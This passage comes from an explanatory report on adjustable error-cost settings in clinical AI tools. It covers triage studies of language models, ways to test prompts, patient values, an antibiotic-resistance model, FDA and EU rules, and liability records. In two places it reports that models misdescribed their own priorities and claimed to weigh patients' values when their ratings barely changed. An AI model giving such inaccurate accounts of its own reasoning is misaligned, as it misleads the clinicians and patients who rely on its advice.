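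Each model was also asked, in a separate conversation, for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. Comparing these probabilities with the model's decisions shows the threshold it used for referral, and Pauker and Kassirer's formula converts that threshold into a ratio of harms. A model that refers patients from a probability of 20% upwards is acting as if a missed emergency were four times as bad as a needless visit. If the prompt had set the ratio at ten, the model should have referred patients from about 9%, so it would have followed the instruction only partly.

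GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering stayed close to the requested ratio across most of the range. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to the ratio when they answered with little or no reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. A slider labelled from 1 to 100 would therefore change these two models' behavior in the right direction, but by less than its numbers imply.

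An earlier paper, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, with less encouraging results. All three models struggled to weigh errors as the prompt specified. The better results in triage may not be due to newer models alone, because the tasks also differed. The models' descriptions of their own priorities were also inaccurate, so a developer can't check a setting by asking the model how cautious it is being.

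### Modes in commercial assistants

No commercial clinical assistant appears to offer a tested choice between fewer missed emergencies and fewer needless referrals. Every assistant has a default balance between the two, which users usually can't see. In an independent test, ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI released in early 2026, recognised only 48% of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other patients. OpenAI has not disclosed the instructions the service ran on.

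The triage study by Yamin and colleagues suggests that strategy explains much of this. GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered the service, was good at ranking patients by urgency. When the researchers told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it identified rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. However, the service had missed more emergencies than a different threshold alone could explain. Each written case also had 16 versions, so the 64 emergencies in this comparison seem to come from only four cases, and the percentages could change a lot with other patients.

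Many language-model products let the user choose a model or how long it reasons. Yamin and colleagues found that these choices changed how heavily missed emergencies were weighted when the prompt gave no ratio. A doctor who switches to a faster mode could therefore get a different balance of errors without knowing it.

### Testing a prompt before giving it a name

Before calling a prompt "safety first", a developer needs to compare it with the same prompt without the strategy, running each several times on the same cases. Keeping the layout identical separates the effect of the strategy from that of the headings. The cases have to include patients who don't need treatment or referral as well as patients who do. The developer can then report the results in the same form as for a threshold, giving the number of additional ill patients found and the number of additional false alarms.

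An instruction can raise or lower accuracy, so its effect needs to be checked separately for each model and each kind of patient. Abdullahi and colleagues found that telling models they were emergency clinicians raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points in emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 in primary care. Averaging the two groups would have hidden most of these changes.

If the prompt states a ratio of error costs, the developer can compare it with the ratio implied by the model's decisions. The result should also stay the same when the prompt is reworded. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives an example of such a test, expressing the same error costs in eight ways, including as an insurance purchase, a bet and a plain ratio. A consistent model should use the same probability threshold for acting in all eight versions.

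Counting errors alone would have missed much of what the "safety first" chair did. A developer should also record how many tests the tool orders, how often it declines to answer and how often it hands the decision to someone else. The surgical study found these effects because its agents had to report their actions in a fixed format that let a program count them.

These tests need repeating whenever the model or its reasoning level changes, just as a tuberculosis programme must recheck its threshold after a software update. A small test won't detect every change. With no misses among 100 emergencies, as in *IyàwóBench*, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3.6%. No published study appears to have tested one named strategy prompt across successive versions of the same clinical product, so nobody knows how long such a test stays valid.

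Developers can avoid some of this work by keeping the strategy out of the prompt. Yamin and colleagues suggest asking the model only for a probability and applying a threshold to it outside the model. Most of the models they tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities but ranked patients well, so a hospital could use a modest sample of its own reviewed cases to find the threshold that gives the balance it wants, though it would have to recheck the threshold after each update. A threshold works for a yes-or-no question, such as whether to send a patient to hospital. It is harder to apply to a treatment plan, which depends on weighing several possible harms rather than on a single probability.

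## Who should set the priority, and who answers for it?

Someone has to decide how much each of those harms counts. If developers fix a tool's objective, they decide for every patient, including patients who would weigh the harms differently. A strategy setting lets other people decide, but it leaves open who they should be and who is responsible if the choice turns out badly.

### Fixed objectives and patients' values

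Di Nucci's *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* responds to an argument by the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall about Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that ranked treatments for cancer patients. McDougall argued that the program threatened patients' autonomy because it applied the same values to everyone, although some patients want further treatment and others prefer palliative care. She also argued that the ranking could make a value judgment look like a calculation with one right answer. She wanted "value-flexible" tools that adapt to what each patient cares about.

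The same argument applies to thresholds. Suppose a program estimates that two women each have a 5% chance of breast cancer. One thinks that missing a cancer would be 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and the other thinks it would be nine times as bad. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, the first woman should have a biopsy if her risk is above 2%, and the second if hers is above 10%, so only the first should have one. A program that applies the same threshold to both will give one of them the wrong advice.

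Di Nucci thinks McDougall exaggerates the threat. Machine learning could take account of patients' values better than overworked oncologists do. In any case, Watson only gives advice, and the doctor and patient then make the decision together. Doctors could also put pressure on patients through the way they presented the options long before software did. (Di Nucci's other objection, that Watson is machine learning and not AI, has little bearing on whose values the ranking reflects.)

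The distinction between advice and decisions works well when the advice is an estimate. A doctor who learns that a treatment has a 60% chance of controlling a tumour can still ask what that chance is worth to the patient. A ranking already reflects someone's decision about what makes one treatment better than another. The doctor can't replace that person's values with the patient's without knowing what they were, and may never mention a treatment ranked near the bottom.

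Even an estimate isn't completely neutral, because developers choose which outcomes to predict. A program that predicts only survival is little help to a patient who cares most about breathing comfortably.

Di Nucci ends with the opposite worry, that including the patient's point of view in the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. This is hard to square with the earlier claim that machine learning is well placed to include patients' values, but it is a fair warning about tools that give only a final recommendation. A tool could show its estimates first and then, separately, the recommendation that follows from the patient's priorities. The doctor would then see what those priorities had changed, which would address much of McDougall's and Di Nucci's concerns.

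Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, propose testing a tool's effect on autonomy by measuring value-congruence, or how well a patient's choice matches what the patient cares about. The measure comes from research on decision aids for patients. A hospital could ask patients about their priorities, randomly assign them to doctors who use a fixed or a flexible version of the tool, and compare how often the treatment fits those priorities. A mismatch wouldn't always be a failure, because people sometimes change their priorities after talking to a doctor. But some test of this kind seems necessary, because the outputs of the language models in the previous section included statements that patients' values had been taken into account even when the models' ratings barely changed.

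### Patients, clinicians and hospitals

Patients have the strongest claim to choose when they alone bear the result. A clinic could ask them how they feel about a missed cancer, a false alarm, or treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them, then set the threshold from their answers. Those answers may depend on how the clinic words the questions, and many people have never heard of overdiagnosis. Some patients will have no preference, and others, such as an unconscious patient with sepsis, can't answer, so the clinic still needs a sensible default.

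A patient's choice can also affect other patients. If many women ask for the most sensitive setting, radiologists have more scans to recheck, and everyone may wait longer for a result.

Clinicians can allow for facts that the tool doesn't have, but their own attitudes may replace the patient's. Clinicians disagreed so widely about when an ovarian tumour justifies advanced surgery that a woman with a 20% risk of cancer would get advanced surgery from some of them and conservative surgery from others, even though her tumour and her wishes are the same.

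Fear of complaints could distort the choice further. A doctor who worries about being blamed for a missed disease has a reason to choose a sensitive setting even for a patient who would rather avoid more tests. The simulated "safety first" surgeon in the previous section behaved much like this, though it did so because it was instructed to.

Despite these problems, designers need not try to keep values out of the tool. *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* points out that the purpose of decision support is to influence decisions. On this view, physicians are autonomous when they can decide in line with their professional goals and the patient's values, and a good tool helps them think through conflicts between those values. A control that shows what clinicians give up with each option would meet this standard much better than a slider with no figures.

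Hospitals know how many alerts their staff can handle and how many follow-up tests their laboratories can run. They can also test settings on past cases, which few individual clinicians have the time or data to do. A standard setting keeps practice consistent, so that a patient's chance of having a polyp found doesn't depend on which preset the endoscopist prefers.

A hospital may choose a setting to save money or cope with a staff shortage, and patients will probably take the resulting advice as purely medical. Such a choice is sometimes acceptable, because a hospital with few radiologists has to limit their work somehow. But the hospital should state its reason, so that patients and doctors can object and managers can revisit the setting when staffing improves.

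*Clinical AI needs visible value labels* proposes labels that would help expose such influences. Developers or evaluators would test a tool on cases where the right answer depends on values, and the label would show whose choices the tool's answers resemble. For instance, a tool might agree with most insurers but disagree with most patients. The label would describe only the majority view in each group, so a doctor would still have to ask the patient what they prefer. If a tool has several settings, each would presumably need its own label.

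### Costs to other patients

Antibiotics are the hardest case, because resistance mostly harms people who aren't there when the doctor chooses the drug. In *Modelling the implementation of narrow versus broader spectrum antibiotics*, Khurana, Curran-Sebastian and colleagues (2024) tried to measure both sides of the trade-off by simulating five years of *E. coli* bloodstream infections in a population of 100,000, using British figures where they could.

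In the model, doctors treat each infection for seven days. For the first two days, on average, they don't know which drugs will work, so they follow a fixed strategy. They then switch to the best drug for the infection. If a patient's bacteria resist the narrow drugs, the daily risk of death is about 2% on those drugs and 1.5% on a drug that works. Every day of treatment slightly increases resistance in the population. Khurana and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times with varying assumptions and compared three strategies for the first two days.

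| Average result after five years | Narrow (co-amoxiclav and gentamicin) | Broader (cefuroxime and gentamicin) | Broadest (meropenem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 28.3 | 27.3 | 25.9 |
| Share of patients who died | 7.95% | 7.66% | 7.25% |
| Infections resistant to the narrow drugs only | 7.7% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| Infections that also resist the broader drugs | 5.4% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| Days of treatment with the broadest drugs | 109 | 121 | 806 |

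The figures imply about 356 patients over the five years. Compared with starting everyone on meropenem, starting with the narrow drugs leads to one more death for about every 145 patients. For each extra death, it avoids about 280 days of treatment with the broadest drugs.

Starting with the narrow drugs led to fewer of the more resistant infections, but more infections that resisted the narrow drugs themselves. The resistance figures are much less certain than the death figures. The gap of 1.3 percentage points in the more resistant infections had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across runs.

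On these figures, meropenem looks like the better choice for both society and the patient, but the model leaves out the most important harm in this comparison, resistance to meropenem. Khurana and colleagues note that resistance to broad drugs is the greater concern, yet in their model meropenem always works, however much doctors use it. The model also ignores other kinds of infection and anything that happens after five years. Meropenem would still save more lives overall unless 280 extra days of its use eventually caused more than one death among the people the model leaves out, and we can't determine from the model whether it would.

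The middle strategy deserves more attention than either extreme. Switching from meropenem to the broader drugs achieves 98% of the possible reduction in use of the broadest drugs, with 58% of the additional deaths. Switching again to the narrow drugs adds the other 42% of those deaths and cuts use of the broadest drugs by only 13 more days, although it also reduces the more resistant infections by another 0.9 points.

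Faster laboratory results would make a narrow strategy less dangerous, because patients would spend less time on a drug that doesn't work. Khurana and colleagues also suggest giving narrow drugs to low-risk patients and broader ones to high-risk patients, but they did not model this. The Early-IDEAS algorithm described earlier takes a similar approach.

If every doctor chose separately, most would have good reason to prefer meropenem, because it lowers their own patient's risk of death and the effect of one prescription on resistance is too small to see. This is a good argument for letting public bodies or hospitals limit the use of broad drugs. The World Health Organization, for example, set a target for 2019–2023 that at least 60% of the antibiotics used in each country should come from its "Access" group, which is mostly narrow drugs.

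A national target doesn't determine what any particular patient should receive. A hospital could meet it mainly by limiting broad drugs for infections in which an ineffective first drug does little harm, and leave doctors free to use them for sepsis. If a tool's recommendation adds some risk for the patient to protect others, the doctor should be able to see how much. Otherwise, doctors may mistake advice that is partly meant to benefit other people for advice about what is best for the patient.

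### Responsibility when a patient comes to harm

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, setting B missed 30 of the 100 who were ill, and setting A would have found 20 of those 30. Suppose one of those 20 suffers serious harm. The developer can say that A was available, and the hospital can say that the doctor was free to change the setting. The doctor can say that B was the hospital's default. If the developer had fixed the threshold, it could not have blamed anyone else for that choice.

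Adjustable settings can therefore shift blame to the user without giving the user much power. If Meyer and Sheridan are right that users often can't identify the best setting, it seems unfair to hold a doctor responsible for failing to find it. Doctors might also blame themselves too readily, as users of the social media feed did.

It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party could have known. Developers can measure each setting's performance and warn users when an update changes it. Hospitals can check those results on their own patients and choose a default. Clinicians can notice when the default doesn't suit a particular patient. A doctor who used an approved setting in an ordinary case would then bear little responsibility, while one who switched to B for convenience despite obvious signs of disease would bear much more.

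After a miss, the more sensitive setting always looks better, even though B spared 135 people a false alarm without their knowing it. Anyone reviewing the case should ask whether B was a reasonable choice for all 1,000 patients, given what people knew at the time. If reviewers look only at the patient who came to harm, clinicians will learn to choose the most sensitive setting to protect themselves.

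Clinicians may already feel exposed. Mingels and Penders analysed interviews and found that clinicians lacked support, including legal support. A hospital could give them some protection by approving a range of settings in writing and explaining when to depart from the default.

### US rules

Under the 21st Century Cures Act, some decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exemption. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

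- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as test results, diagnoses and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

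FDA's examples show where several of the tools in earlier sections would probably fall.

| What the software does | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plans radiotherapy from a patient's scans | Device | Analyses images and produces a specific treatment plan |
| Marks abnormalities on an image | Device | Analyses images |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Device | Gives a specific warning for an urgent decision |
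| Lists cancer drugs in order of priority and explains the order | Not a device | The doctor has time to review the studies behind the list |
| Recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | Only one option is clinically appropriate |

FDA relaxes its rules when only one option is clinically appropriate, but a choice between narrow-first and broad-first settings makes sense only when more than one option is appropriate. A tool that uses such a setting to pick one of two acceptable antibiotics may therefore not qualify for the relaxed rules. If it listed both drugs in order of priority, it might qualify for the exemption instead.

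Urgency also affects whether a tool counts as a medical device. FDA does not expect a professional to have time to review the basis of a recommendation when a decision is critical and time-sensitive. So a tool that helps doctors choose antibiotics for sepsis would probably be a device, whether or not they could adjust it.

FDA gives no specific advice about settings that change a tool's objective, but some of its examples involve similar features. Exempt software can offer sets of orders tailored to a clinician's preference, or flag test results outside a range that the clinician or laboratory has chosen. FDA also doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for a tool that takes account of patients' preferences when drafting treatment plans for cognitive impairment. So neither an adjustable limit nor the use of patients' values seems enough to bring software under those rules.

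The FDA regards software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers as a device. A tool that collects a patient's priorities and then advises the doctor could therefore face lighter rules than one that advises the patient directly.

The fourth condition has the most to do with hidden trade-offs. FDA recommends that developers meet it by describing in plain language how the software works and how well it performed in testing, and by having the software flag missing or unexpected patient data. In FDA's example of an exempt cancer tool, the doctor can also see the basis for the order of the drugs. The active setting seems to be part of that basis, since a doctor can't judge why a narrow antibiotic came first without knowing that the tool favours narrow antibiotics. However, FDA does not say this explicitly, and its recommendations are not binding.

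In January 2025, FDA announced draft guidance for software that counts as a device (*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, 2025). The draft encourages manufacturers to explain clearly what the AI does, what its limits are and how to use it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *FDA releases draft guidance on AI enabled medical devices*. For a polyp detector, this could reasonably include giving the sensitivity and false-alarm rate of each preset. An FDA agenda places the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority groups. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI was among FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

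Manufacturers generally need further FDA review before changing an approved device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes an exception for changes that follow a plan FDA has already accepted, as long as the device stays safe and effective. These plans include requirements for labelling or for notifying users. A plan could commit the manufacturer to publishing a new threshold with every update, which would have helped the tuberculosis programmes whose old thresholds stopped working.

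The FDA has not settled its approach to medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) asking for comments on how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper creates no new duties.

Since January 2025, developers of federally certified electronic health records in the US have had to let users see information about the predictive tools they supply, such as the intended use, training data and test results. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing this requirement. The existing rule covers general information about the tool and doesn't require developers to disclose which setting is active for a particular patient.

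### European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs certification by an outside body. Manufacturers of high-risk systems must provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. They must also design the system so that people can understand its output, override it and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Hospitals must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

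The EU AI Act has no rule about strategy settings. But users would learn little from a single accuracy figure for a tool with two presets, so the Act's duty to explain accuracy arguably calls for a figure for each. This duty was originally set to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until August 2028.

### Liability and records

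Under existing law, an injured patient can sue several parties, though the law wasn't written with strategy settings in mind. In the United States, state courts generally ask whether the clinician took reasonable care and whether the product was defective or came without adequate warnings. A revised EU directive on defective products, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, makes clear that software counts as a product. It is uncertain how a court would divide responsibility for a badly chosen preset, and much would depend on what the manufacturer had told users about it.

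Responsibility for a missed diagnosis would also depend on the records. Suppose setting A flags patients with a score above 0.30 and setting B flags those above 0.40. If B missed a patient who scored 0.35, A would have flagged that patient. If the score was 0.10, neither setting would have flagged the patient, so the doctor's choice made no difference. Without the score, nobody can tell these cases apart. A useful record would include the score, the software version, the active setting and the name of whoever chose it.

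The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A missed cancer may not come to light for years, by which time the hospital may have deleted the logs. A log could also meet a general duty to record events without showing which setting was in use, so hospitals may need to ask for that record when they buy the software.

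Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a fuller kind of record. They divide tools into five levels, from those that only provide information to those that manage care and adapt on their own. For each task, a hospital would record what the tool may do, under what conditions, and the evidence that this is safe. If those conditions no longer held, the hospital would restrict or suspend the tool. The proposal is not a legal requirement, and Liu and Liu acknowledge that researchers still have to test whether it is practical and improves care.

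Their levels measure how much a tool may do on its own, not which errors it favours, but the two interact. When a tool only gives advice, a more sensitive setting gives doctors more alerts to consider. When a tool can order tests without approval for each case, the same change sends more patients for tests before anyone has considered whether the tests are needed. A hospital that gives a tool more freedom to act should review the tool's strategy setting at the same time.

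Logs could make clinicians more defensive if managers examine them only after something has gone wrong, since managers would mostly see cases where a disease was missed under the chosen setting. Regularly reviewing the records of a random sample of patients, including those who had false alarms, would give a fairer picture of what each setting does.
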